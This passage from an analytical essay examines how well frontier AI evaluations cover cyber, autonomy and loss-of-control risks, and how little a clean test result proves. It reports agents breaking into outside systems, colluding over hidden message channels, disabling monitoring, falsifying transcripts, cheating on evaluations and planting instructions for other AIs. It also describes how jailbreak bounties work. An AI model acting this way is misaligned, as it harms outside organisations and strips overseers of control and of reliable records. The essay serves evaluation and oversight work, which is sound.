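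OpenAI could reasonably rely on incomplete evidence here because it was using that evidence to require more protection. A mistaken Critical rating wastes time and inconveniences some users, but a rating that is too low could leave a dangerous model poorly guarded. Equally limited experiments would not have been enough to declare Astra safe.

The published tests still stop well short of the disasters that OpenAI worries about, which include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. Astra's results show that it can find and exploit flaws such attacks might need, but not whether it could keep an industrial plant shut down or move through a bank's network while the bank's security team was trying to stop it.

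Safeguard tests have a similar limit. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI points out that a user can split an attack into harmless-looking steps across several sessions or accounts. A refusal rate for individual requests can't measure how well the safeguards would detect such an attack.

### Coverage at other developers

Anthropic's cyber results are harder to connect to a decision. Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, but version 3.0 of Anthropic's main policy set no threshold for cyberattacks, so readers can't tell from it which result would have required stronger protections. Some of the most useful evidence about Anthropic's models comes from AISI, which did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

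Google DeepMind has a cyber threshold and has explained how an attack breaks down into stages in more detail than the other developers. The scores in its framework paper illustrate the method, but they come from a single model from early 2025 and don't measure the company's current models.

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, publishes much less, and the Future of Life Institute found nothing from it about elicitation. Government tests partly make up for this by letting outsiders compare Z.ai's model with Anthropic's. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the 32-step range on average and scored 24% on ExploitBench. AISI found that it got as far on the range as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier.

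These comparisons mostly concern what models can do. AISI and CAISI reported less about safeguards, but they found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests.

### Is cyber the best-covered domain?

Cyber is arguably the best-covered domain, largely because a program can run thousands of attempts and score each one without a specialist, whereas a biologist may need hours to judge a single plan. Success in a cyber test can also be much more direct evidence of danger. A working exploit for a real browser is dangerous in itself, while a high score on virology questions is only a sign that a model might be able to help in a laboratory.

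Automatic checks can show that a model obtained the flag, but not whether it did so in the intended way. AISI found cheating in all five frontier models it tested from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Counting these runs as successes could overstate a model's hacking skill, although some ways of cheating take considerable skill.

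The scoring software can also be wrong. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, which tests how well models find software flaws, could not accurately identify which flaw a model had triggered. OpenAI added a second AI agent to examine each solution. This probably makes the scores more accurate, but it also makes them depend on another model's judgement.

A larger problem is that testers tend to build tests that are easy to score. A program can check whether a model read a protected file, but it is much harder to check whether a security team would have noticed or whether an employee would have believed a fake message. As a result, the tests cover finding and exploiting flaws in great depth, and evasion, persistence and deception much less.

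Industrial systems also get little testing. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish the Cooling Tower test, AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network.

Cyber is probably the best-tested catastrophic risk, but its lead over the others is largest on tasks where success is easiest to score. The published evidence about attacks on a well-defended hospital is much weaker than one would expect from the number of cyber benchmarks.

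More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 exploit-building challenges. The updated version that OpenAI used for Astra keeps the test environment offline throughout each run. This is sensible, but an offline model can't research a target on the internet, which makes reconnaissance, one of the stages that testers already neglect, even harder to test.

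## How fully are the risks of models acting on their own tested?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. It wasn't testing whether they would keep to their assigned targets, and a hacking score doesn't measure that.

Company policies usually discuss such risks under "autonomy" or "loss of control". These terms cover four different things:

| Meaning | What testers want to know | Ability or tendency |
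|---|---|---|
| Long independent work | How long a task can the model finish without help? | Ability |
| Self-replication | Could it copy itself to other computers and keep running there? | Ability |
| Automated AI research | Could it do the work of AI researchers? | Ability |
| Acting against instructions | Will it do things that nobody authorised? | Tendency |

A model could have all three abilities in the table, meaning it can do these things when asked, yet have no tendency to misuse them on its own. A much weaker model could disobey constantly.

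### Why tendencies need a different test

Suppose the bank gives an AI agent the job of matching incoming payments to invoices. Testers check whether the agent can move money out of a customer's account by telling it to try on a copy of the system with invented customers. They give it good tools and many attempts, and one success shows that it can.

To test whether an agent would take money unprompted, developers have to give it ordinary invoices to process and a way to move money, then watch what it does. Telling it to take the money would only show whether it follows instructions. Developers should also vary the situation, since an agent that behaves well on easy invoices may behave differently when an invoice has no matching payment. Even a hundred well-behaved runs don't rule out the agent taking money in the next one.

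The EU Code also lists capabilities separately from "propensities". The capabilities include evading human oversight and automating AI research, and the propensities include seeking power and colluding with other AI models.

An evaluation can test a model's abilities thoroughly without testing how the model tends to behave. METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 examined whether the model could speed up AI research. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR states that its summary doesn't assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour follows the intended goals and limits.

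### Task horizons and their ceiling

METR's best-known measure of long independent work is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. To estimate the horizon, METR has models attempt tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, fits a curve to the success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

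In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By mid-2025, they completed more than 40%.

This method works only while models still fail many of the longest tasks. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes 80% of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at some length beyond them, and that length depends mostly on the shape of curve that METR assumes. Cheating adds to the uncertainty, as METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A developer therefore can't use the horizon to show that one of today's strongest models is unable to work alone for a week.

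The horizon also usually describes one agent working on one task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents that attacked Hugging Face pooled their discoveries and reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Measuring any single agent would have understated what the group could do.

### Testing self-replication in parts

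RepliBench, AISI's benchmark for self-replication, has 20 evaluations. They cover four things a model would have to do to spread without help: obtain its own weights, obtain computing power, install a copy of itself there, and keep it running. In one task, the model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

AISI tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

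A model's success rates on individual stages overstate its chance of completing all four. If it had a 60% chance at each stage and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. It would also have to stay undetected throughout. But these results are more than a year old, and the strongest models have improved a lot since, so they may now be less weak in the later stages.

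AISI's tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and it warns that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to. When it published these results, AISI had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

### Testing automated AI research

Testers can give a model a research task with a measurable result, such as making a training program run faster, and compare its performance with that of human engineers. AISI's tests of autonomy include simplified tasks of this kind. Fixed tasks are quick to repeat for each new model, but they leave out much of a researcher's job, including choosing what to work on.

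Another approach is to measure how much AI has sped up a developer's research as a whole, as METR did at Anthropic. This covers more than the quick tests do, but by the time a developer can show that its research has doubled in speed, the model that doubled it has been in use for some time. The quick tests are therefore still useful as early warnings.

### Tests in staged situations

Researchers test for a tendency by staging a situation like the one with the invoices, or by searching the records of other tests for misbehaviour. AISI searched records to look for sandbagging, having already shown that models can hide their abilities when told to. It ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests and found no model that reasoned about underperforming on its own initiative, although a few models noticed the evaluation and acted differently.

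That result is mildly reassuring, but AISI also found that its monitors became less accurate on complex tasks, partly because deliberate failure can look like an honest mistake.

Test conditions may affect what a model tends to do even more than what it can do. After the break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this rate can be more than 100 times lower when the model runs with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software.

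Suppose a model does this in 10% of runs in the research setting and 0.1% in the product. Testers would almost certainly see it in 100 runs of the research version, but would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it in 100 runs of the product. The lower rate makes ChatGPT's users safer, but a test of the product would probably have missed the danger inside the company, where OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents without those protections.

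### What public benchmarks leave out

Developers can't fill these gaps with standard public benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities in the EU Code. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AI model whose labels agreed best with theirs, labelled the full set.

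None of the questions tested whether a model could evade oversight, replicate itself or do AI research. None tested whether models would collude with each other, as OpenAI's agents did a year later.

Prandi and colleagues linked 844 questions, or 0.4%, to loss of control, but that figure overstates how well the risk is tested. Of those questions, 813 are about misalignment and only 31 are about other aspects of loss of control. Most of the misalignment questions test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, and a model could answer them all correctly and still ignore its instructions.

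The study covers public benchmarks, not companies' private tests, so it doesn't show that developers fail to test for loss of control. It also leaves out specialised benchmarks such as RepliBench. Five of its six benchmarks came from a list of benchmarks that developers commonly report, and they mainly test knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias.

Counting questions is a crude measure too, because it gives a multiple-choice question the same weight as a task that takes an agent ten hours. By the same method, Prandi and colleagues found 88% coverage of harmful manipulation, because they counted questions about factual errors and social bias as relevant to it. The figure is therefore weak evidence that developers have nearly finished testing for manipulation.

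The study shows that a developer can't demonstrate coverage of loss of control by reporting its scores on the usual benchmarks. The developer needs specialised tests, and outsiders can judge those only if someone publishes them.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The unauthorised actions of 2026 can also be used to check coverage, by asking whether earlier tests had covered each behaviour, whether anyone missed or discounted the result, and what the developer added afterwards.

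METR had examined the general danger months before July. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that these agents could set up a small group operating without people's knowledge, and that they might have a reason to. METR calls such a group a "rogue deployment". But the assessment ended in mid-March, and OpenAI didn't start the training runs that produced the main attacking model until May and June.

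That model was for internal research only, and OpenAI's written rules cover such models only in part. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but models in internal use only "in some cases". The *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development only for models at the Critical level.

OpenAI received warnings. In May, agents in training found unintended ways to leave messages for each other and reach the internet, and an internal team noticed both late that month. On June 27, a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The company repaired the service and resumed its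 cyber tests two days later.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, three days before an alert from OpenAI's monitoring led the company to its own agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report showed that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

So the tests were incomplete, but the response also failed, because staff already had evidence of the behaviour and let the run continue. More benchmarks would not have helped with that. METR couldn't explain the decision, because its investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or the company's own investigation.

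OpenAI also had AI monitors that might have prevented the attack. They read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI added

Besides the new evaluation and wider monitoring, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after any of the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of June 27. OpenAI also plans to test alignment throughout development, including for models it never releases, and it has asked the outside evaluator Transluce to find what its alignment tests are missing.

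Some of these additions are easier to trust than others. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour. The improved monitors recognise the July attack, as expected, but this is weaker evidence of how they would handle a different one. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one.

Monitoring can also fail because agents interfere with it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes the state's lawsuit. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

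The records that testers read may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, to hide how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI says it saw attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Testers therefore need a record that the agent can't edit, especially when they are testing whether the agent follows instructions.

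OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. In its version of ExploitGym at the time, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board. The link is strong, but the UK institute's results suggest that removing impossible tasks would not be enough.

### Three more cases

AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. SecurityBrief UK reports that agents tried to persuade real people to run malicious code, and that one tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. Some agents went beyond their authorised scope even when they had a legitimate way to complete the task.

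AISI had already tested for related behaviour and had found models cheating in its cyber evaluations. But checking for cheating within a test is different from checking whether an agent contacts strangers outside it. In this case, security monitoring flagged unusual activity, and investigators then discovered what the agents had done. The published count is useful because it includes the number of runs, so readers can calculate that at most 19 of the 122 runs, or about 16%, involved an unsanctioned action. Companies' incident reports rarely include enough information to calculate this.

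Anthropic's case was different because the testing environments themselves were faulty. Its models reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the models had then breached the real systems of three outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April.

These evaluations tested hacking ability, so a successful break-in could look like a good result. Whether it also showed a dangerous tendency depends on the information available to the model. If that information reasonably suggested that a real company's server was part of the exercise, the testers were mainly at fault. If there were clear signs that the server belonged to an outsider and the agent continued anyway, the model failed too. A good test of this tendency would mix permitted and forbidden targets, label them clearly in some runs and ambiguously in others,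 and record whether the agent stops to check.

Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30, months after the earliest of these evaluations, which suggests it was slow to recognise them. METR is now investigating. ITPro reported that the misconfigurations behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta came from Irregular, the security company that also evaluated Astra. If several developers rely on the same outside tester, one mistake in its setup can affect them all.

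The remaining case concerns the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state's lawsuit also accuses OpenAI's agents of entering foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, but the article doesn't name the country.

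Neither article explains whether OpenAI had tested for such behaviour, when it noticed, or what it changed in response to this case. The incident is a reason to test whether agents respect the limits of outside websites, but it gives little evidence of why earlier tests didn't prevent it. OpenAI might not have tested for the tendency itself, or someone might have seen a warning and dismissed it, as happened in June.

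### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI did shelve the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within the scope of its tasks. It had planned to release the model to the public in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision to shelve it in September, citing the Wall Street Journal.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can detect the behaviour and that the company will sometimes act on the result. Shelving a flagship model is expensive, so OpenAI had a strong incentive to look for a harmless explanation first. Unlike in June, the company acted on the result before outsiders were harmed.

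However, OpenAI knew by then what to look for, because hundreds of its agents had left their assigned scope in July. It had since built a test for one form of that behaviour and promised more tests. Catching the same problem in the next model shows that the company learned from the incident, but it is much weaker evidence that its tests would catch a tendency that hasn't yet caused an incident.

Withholding a model from release also doesn't stop its developer from using it internally. The main model in the July attack was never going to be released, so even a perfect pre-release test would not have stopped the attack.

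### One success and several failures

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" when he sued OpenAI in November, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

Even if the number is right, it doesn't measure how good OpenAI's tests are. Suppose one company's models develop 200 dangerous behaviours and its tests catch 180 of them before they cause an incident. Another company's models develop 25, and its tests catch five. Both companies then have 20 incidents, although the first caught 90% of the behaviours and the second only 20%. The public mostly sees the incidents, because a breach of another company is hard to hide, while a problem that testers catch early can stay private. The shelving of GPT-6.1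 Astra became public partly because it was such a large decision.

Because one success can't prove that the other gaps have closed, the failures are more informative about where coverage is missing. Each incident proves that a gap existed. The Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's breaches and AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions all happened during tests. A capable model could cause harm during an evaluation, but testers had treated evaluations as a safe place to measure danger.

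For each known unauthorised behaviour, developers could publish whether a planned test, routine monitoring or an outsider found it first, and how many runs they examined. If outsiders kept finding new kinds of behaviour first, that would be strong evidence that the tests were too narrow, even if a system card listed many of them.

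## If testers find nothing, what has been shown?

When testers find a harmful output or ability, they prove that the model is capable of it. A null result, in which they find neither, is harder to interpret, because a dangerous model can also pass if testers make too few attempts or look in the wrong place. Statistical methods help a lot with the problem of too few attempts, but much less with the problem of looking in the wrong place.

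### How much a clean run can rule out

The testers at the bank asked its AI assistant 500 times to change the phone number on someone else's account, and it refused every time. Suppose the attempts are independent and the assistant would comply with a fraction *p* of such requests, called its harm rate. Then the chance that it refuses one request is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it refuses all *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

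The usual upper limit is the harm rate *p* at which *n* attempts would all come back clean only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a rate very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 500 clean attempts the limit is 3/500, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the assistant complies with fewer than six in a thousand such requests, but not that it never complies.

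Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. But a model that complies once in 1,000 requests would still pass the whole test 59.4% of the time. Kaur calculates the chance of passing for other harm rates and test sizes:

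| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public tests that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so these tests are good at ruling out common failures but poor at ruling out rare ones. Kaur uses the point about common failures to answer critics who consider such tests worthless. If a model fails once in 100 requests on average, its chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure is below 5%.

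Whether a given limit is low enough depends on the harm and on how often people will try. If the true rate is exactly 0.57%, an attacker who makes 120 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The limit needs to be lower for instructions for a pathogen, which no one can take back, than for losses a bank can fix by refunding a few customers.

### Why 500 prompts may count as ten

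The calculation assumes independent attempts, and the bank's 500 attempts were versions of one request. If the assistant refuses the first version, it will probably refuse the others for the same reason. Survey statisticians correct for this by estimating an effective sample size:

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of attempts in each group of similar ones, and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. Every attempt counts in full if *ρ* is 0, and each group counts as a single attempt if *ρ* is 1. Kaur's example has groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, which reduces 520 prompts to an effective sample size of about 153. The bank has one group of 500, so with the same correlation its effective sample size is about ten.

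The formula is an approximation, and Kaur recommends using a statistical model of the groups for any limit a company publishes. But the formula is still a useful warning against generating thousands of rewordings to make a test look large.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

A limit on the harm rate is not yet a judgement about whether the model is safe. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the clean result would be for a dangerous model and for an acceptable one. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial of the test procedure produces a failure if the model is dangerous, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. After *n* independent clean trials, the ratio is:

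[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

The developer multiplies its earlier odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Suppose the developer counts a model as dangerous if it fails once in 1,000 prompts and as acceptable if it fails once in 2,000, and initially gives each possibility a 50% probability. A dangerous model is 0.77 times as likely as an acceptable one to get through 520 prompts without failing. If the model does so, the probability that it is dangerous falls only to about 44%.

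Now suppose a team of experts breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and the probability falls to 10%. The fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence.

A team that breaks almost everything is much less useful. If it breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a particular model may just mean that it performed worse than usual. Five clean campaigns by this team provide slightly less evidence than one by the first team. Kaur chose these percentages to illustrate the formula and did not measure them on real teams.

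The experts' whole campaign counts as one trial, even if they sent a thousand prompts. They chose each prompt based on the earlier answers, so if they misunderstood the model at the start, hundreds of attempts may have failed for that one reason. A second trial requires a fresh start, with different people or at least a different random seed, and no shared notes. Kaur thinks the most likely way to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favour is to count each prompt in a campaign as a separate trial.

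To estimate *q*₁, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous ability. They run the same procedure on it and record how often they find the ability. Without a control, a reader can't tell whether testers found nothing because the model is safe or because the test is weak. For a safeguard test, the control could be the same product with one important filter switched off.

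The control also needs enough trials. If the testers succeed in all ten control runs, they can say with 95% confidence only that *q*₁ is at least 74%. According to Kaur, companies routinely build suitable control models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Estimating *q*₀ is even harder, because the testers need a model they agree is acceptable. A high guess is cautious because it makes a clean result weaker evidence.

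### What a company would have to report

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and category of harm. The main ones cover:

- *The test*: the threat model, the procedure, and whether one trial is a prompt or a campaign
- *The counts*: trials, failures, responses per prompt, and the correlation between similar attempts
- *The sensitivity*: how often the procedure succeeds on dangerous and on acceptable models, and the likelihood ratio that follows
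- *The claim*: the upper limit on the harm rate, and the strongest conclusion that the test supports
- *The reach*: how well results hold for reworded requests, unfamiliar attacks and real users

The template also requires the developer to state how much evidence it needs. Suppose a regulator considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and before testing thinks the model is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable. Release is then justified only if the test results are at most 1/100 as likely from a dangerous model as from an acceptable one, which is a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. If acceptable models fail half as often as dangerous ones, reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts without a failure when dangerous models fail on 1 prompt in 100, and 92,097 when they fail on 1 in 10,000.

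In the last field, the developer says whether the harm may be too rare for any affordable test to rule out. If so, Kaur wants the developer to admit this and name the other evidence it relies on, for example in a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough).

With this template, the bank would have to report, along with its 500 attempts and no failures, that all 500 were versions of one request, that it had not estimated the correlation between them, and that it had never tried the test on an assistant with a known weakness. A reader would then see how little the result showed.

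Kaur also reviewed nine public disclosures from 2023 to May 2025, including those for GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini and Llama 3. Only one harm rate in the nine came with exact counts of both failures and trials, and no disclosure reported the correlation. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it doesn't cover 2026 system cards.

Anthropic's 2023 disclosure for Claude 2 shows why exact counts aren't always enough. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the exact rate per response, and responses are what users receive.

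### Attackers do not sample at random

The obvious objection is that an average harm rate describes random requests, while an attacker looks for the worst one. Suppose one phrasing in a billion always defeats the bank's assistant. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, so the measured harm rate would be close to zero. An attacker who revised the wording after each refusal might find it in a week and sell it, and the attackers who bought it would then succeed almost every time.

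Kaur accepts that a clean result on one set of requests puts no limit on failures in a different set unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public test, with 9,089 requests from real chat users. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This is weak evidence about catastrophic risks, though, because the users were mostly ordinary people and a test of attacks ought to look different from ordinary chat. A comparison with real attacks would be better, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

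Treating a whole campaign as one trial partly answers the objection, since a campaign includes the search for the worst case. But the answer is weaker if real attackers have more skill, time or money than the testers, because *q*₁ is then lower for the testers than for the attackers.

Another weakness is that Kaur assumes the harm rates. No one has reliably measured how often a model would give useful help with a biological weapon, and Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is too rare to test. So the conclusion that current tests fall far short for catastrophic risks depends on how rare the failures are. The comparison with a model that fails half as often is also an assumption, but it matters less. If an acceptable model never failed, 520 clean prompts would give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77, which is still weak evidence.

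Undetected failures raise the upper limit on the harm rate. If a grader notices only half of the harmful answers, then after 500 apparently clean attempts the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, twice the usual limit.

These objections mostly strengthen Kaur's warning about small tests, since smarter attackers and unreliable graders both make a clean result less reassuring, but they weaken the optimistic half of the paper. A test of 520 prompts with no failures can rule out a 1% failure rate for requests like those in the test, but not for an attacker who tries something else.

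### Estimating the failures that nobody has seen

A developer also wants to know whether its testers have missed any kinds of failure. The Good–Turing estimate offers a partial answer.

Suppose testers have made 200 findings and sorted them into kinds, and 30 of the findings are the only example of their kind. If any one of those 30 had come last, it would have been a new kind to the testers. The next finding therefore has about a 30/200, or 15%, chance of being a new kind.

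The estimate applies to the next finding by similar testers using similar methods. If all 200 findings came from people typing English into a chat window, they are a poor guide to what a team with coding agents would find. The estimate is also a poor guide to severity, because the next new kind of finding could be trivial or catastrophic. The result depends on how finely the testers sort their findings, just as a coverage percentage depends on how a company divides up the routes. If the testers have found nothing, the method doesn't apply, because there are no findings to sort.

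The number of vulnerabilities testers find can depend heavily on their method. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with four methods, using the same number of queries for each. Human experts found 12 confirmed vulnerabilities, fixed templates found 18, an existing automated method found 23, and the team's own automated search found 47. The team's search kept finding new ones after the other methods had levelled off. The team was comparing its own method with rivals on a single model, so the size of the advantage may not hold elsewhere. But a developer that used only the experts could easily have assumed that the 12 vulnerabilities they found were the only ones.

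### When to stop

Software testers commonly stop either once the tests have run every line or branch of the program, or once new bugs have become rare. The first rule has no close equivalent for AI models, because nobody has a complete list of the behaviours to check. The second rule does have one, and researchers who test software with huge numbers of random inputs already use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop.

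*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas in a rule for when to stop simulated tests of self-driving cars. Testing may stop when the latest batch of runs has added almost no coverage and almost no new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, every required condition has been covered, and few of the results are simulator errors. The testers choose the exact tolerances.

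Cui and colleagues also separate the conditions that testers requested from those that occurred. A request for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night may produce a dry afternoon with no pedestrians. In their main experiment, 56 of 360 requests were only partly realised. AI red teams can have the same problem. If a plan calls for 100 long conversations about a weapon and the model ends 60 of them at the first message, the team has tested only 40 long conversations.

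Testing self-driving cars is easier in one respect, because pedestrians don't usually study the car's software for weaknesses. When testers stop finding new problems in an AI model, they may only have run out of ideas. Before ending the tests, a developer could bring in one new team with different methods. If most of the problems that team finds are new, the earlier lack of findings was weak evidence that few problems remained.

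Another approach is to forecast failures from test results. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test query would produce a particular harmful behaviour. That probability can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They found that the highest probabilities rise predictably with the number of queries, and used this pattern to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

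This forecast gets more information from each query than a count of failures does, and it addresses the difference between a small test and a product with millions of users. But it assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it works better for growing numbers of ordinary users than for an attacker who invents a new approach.

### The bounty that found nothing and the challenge that did

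Anthropic has run two large tests that show how these problems combine. Both concerned its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what goes into and comes out of a model. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Attackers tried to find a universal jailbreak, which here had to produce detailed answers to every question on a list. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives these details:

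| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | One week in February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on CBRN | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

The bounty used a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic reworked the system before opening the public challenge. The prototype may have been harder to break because it refused so much. Participants in the challenge also got immediate feedback from an automated grader, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked.

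But chance could explain the different results even if the systems were equally hard to jailbreak. One of the 339 participants in the challenge found a clearly universal jailbreak. If each participant in the bounty had the same chance of success, there was about a 58% chance that all 183 would fail. Measured by time instead, one success in 3,700 hours implies about a 44% chance of finding nothing in 3,000 hours. These estimates are rough because participants differ in skill, but the bounty's lack of a success was clearly weak evidence that no universal jailbreak existed.

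Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days of the challenge, but four participants did in the last two. If the test had ended after five days, it would have produced another null result. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams shared $55,000 in rewards, so the number of independent attackers is uncertain.

Whether testers found nothing also depends on what counts as a finding. The software developer Simon Willison objected during the challenge that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous in the hands of someone who needs help with a whole project, but an attacker stuck on one step needs only one answer. Anthropic's chart supports the objection, showing that all 339 participants passed the first question and four passed the eighth.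 Reporting partial successes in the bounty would have been more useful than stating that no one had completed the list.

Anthropic had other evidence that the protection was imperfect. In an automated test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The run without classifiers served as a positive control, showing that the prompts could defeat an unprotected model.

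The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% for one question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if graded again. That share is small, but testers were looking for a single success among more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

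Anthropic later built a successor that uses less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. At the challenge's rate of one success in 3,700 hours, testers would find nothing in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. This result alone therefore doesn't show that the new system is stronger, though it may well be.

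### Success rates that measure different things

The classifier tests produced success rates of 4.4% per prompt and about 0.3% per participant. These rates count different things, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that people are worse attackers than software. Comparisons between companies often contain the same mistake in a less obvious form.

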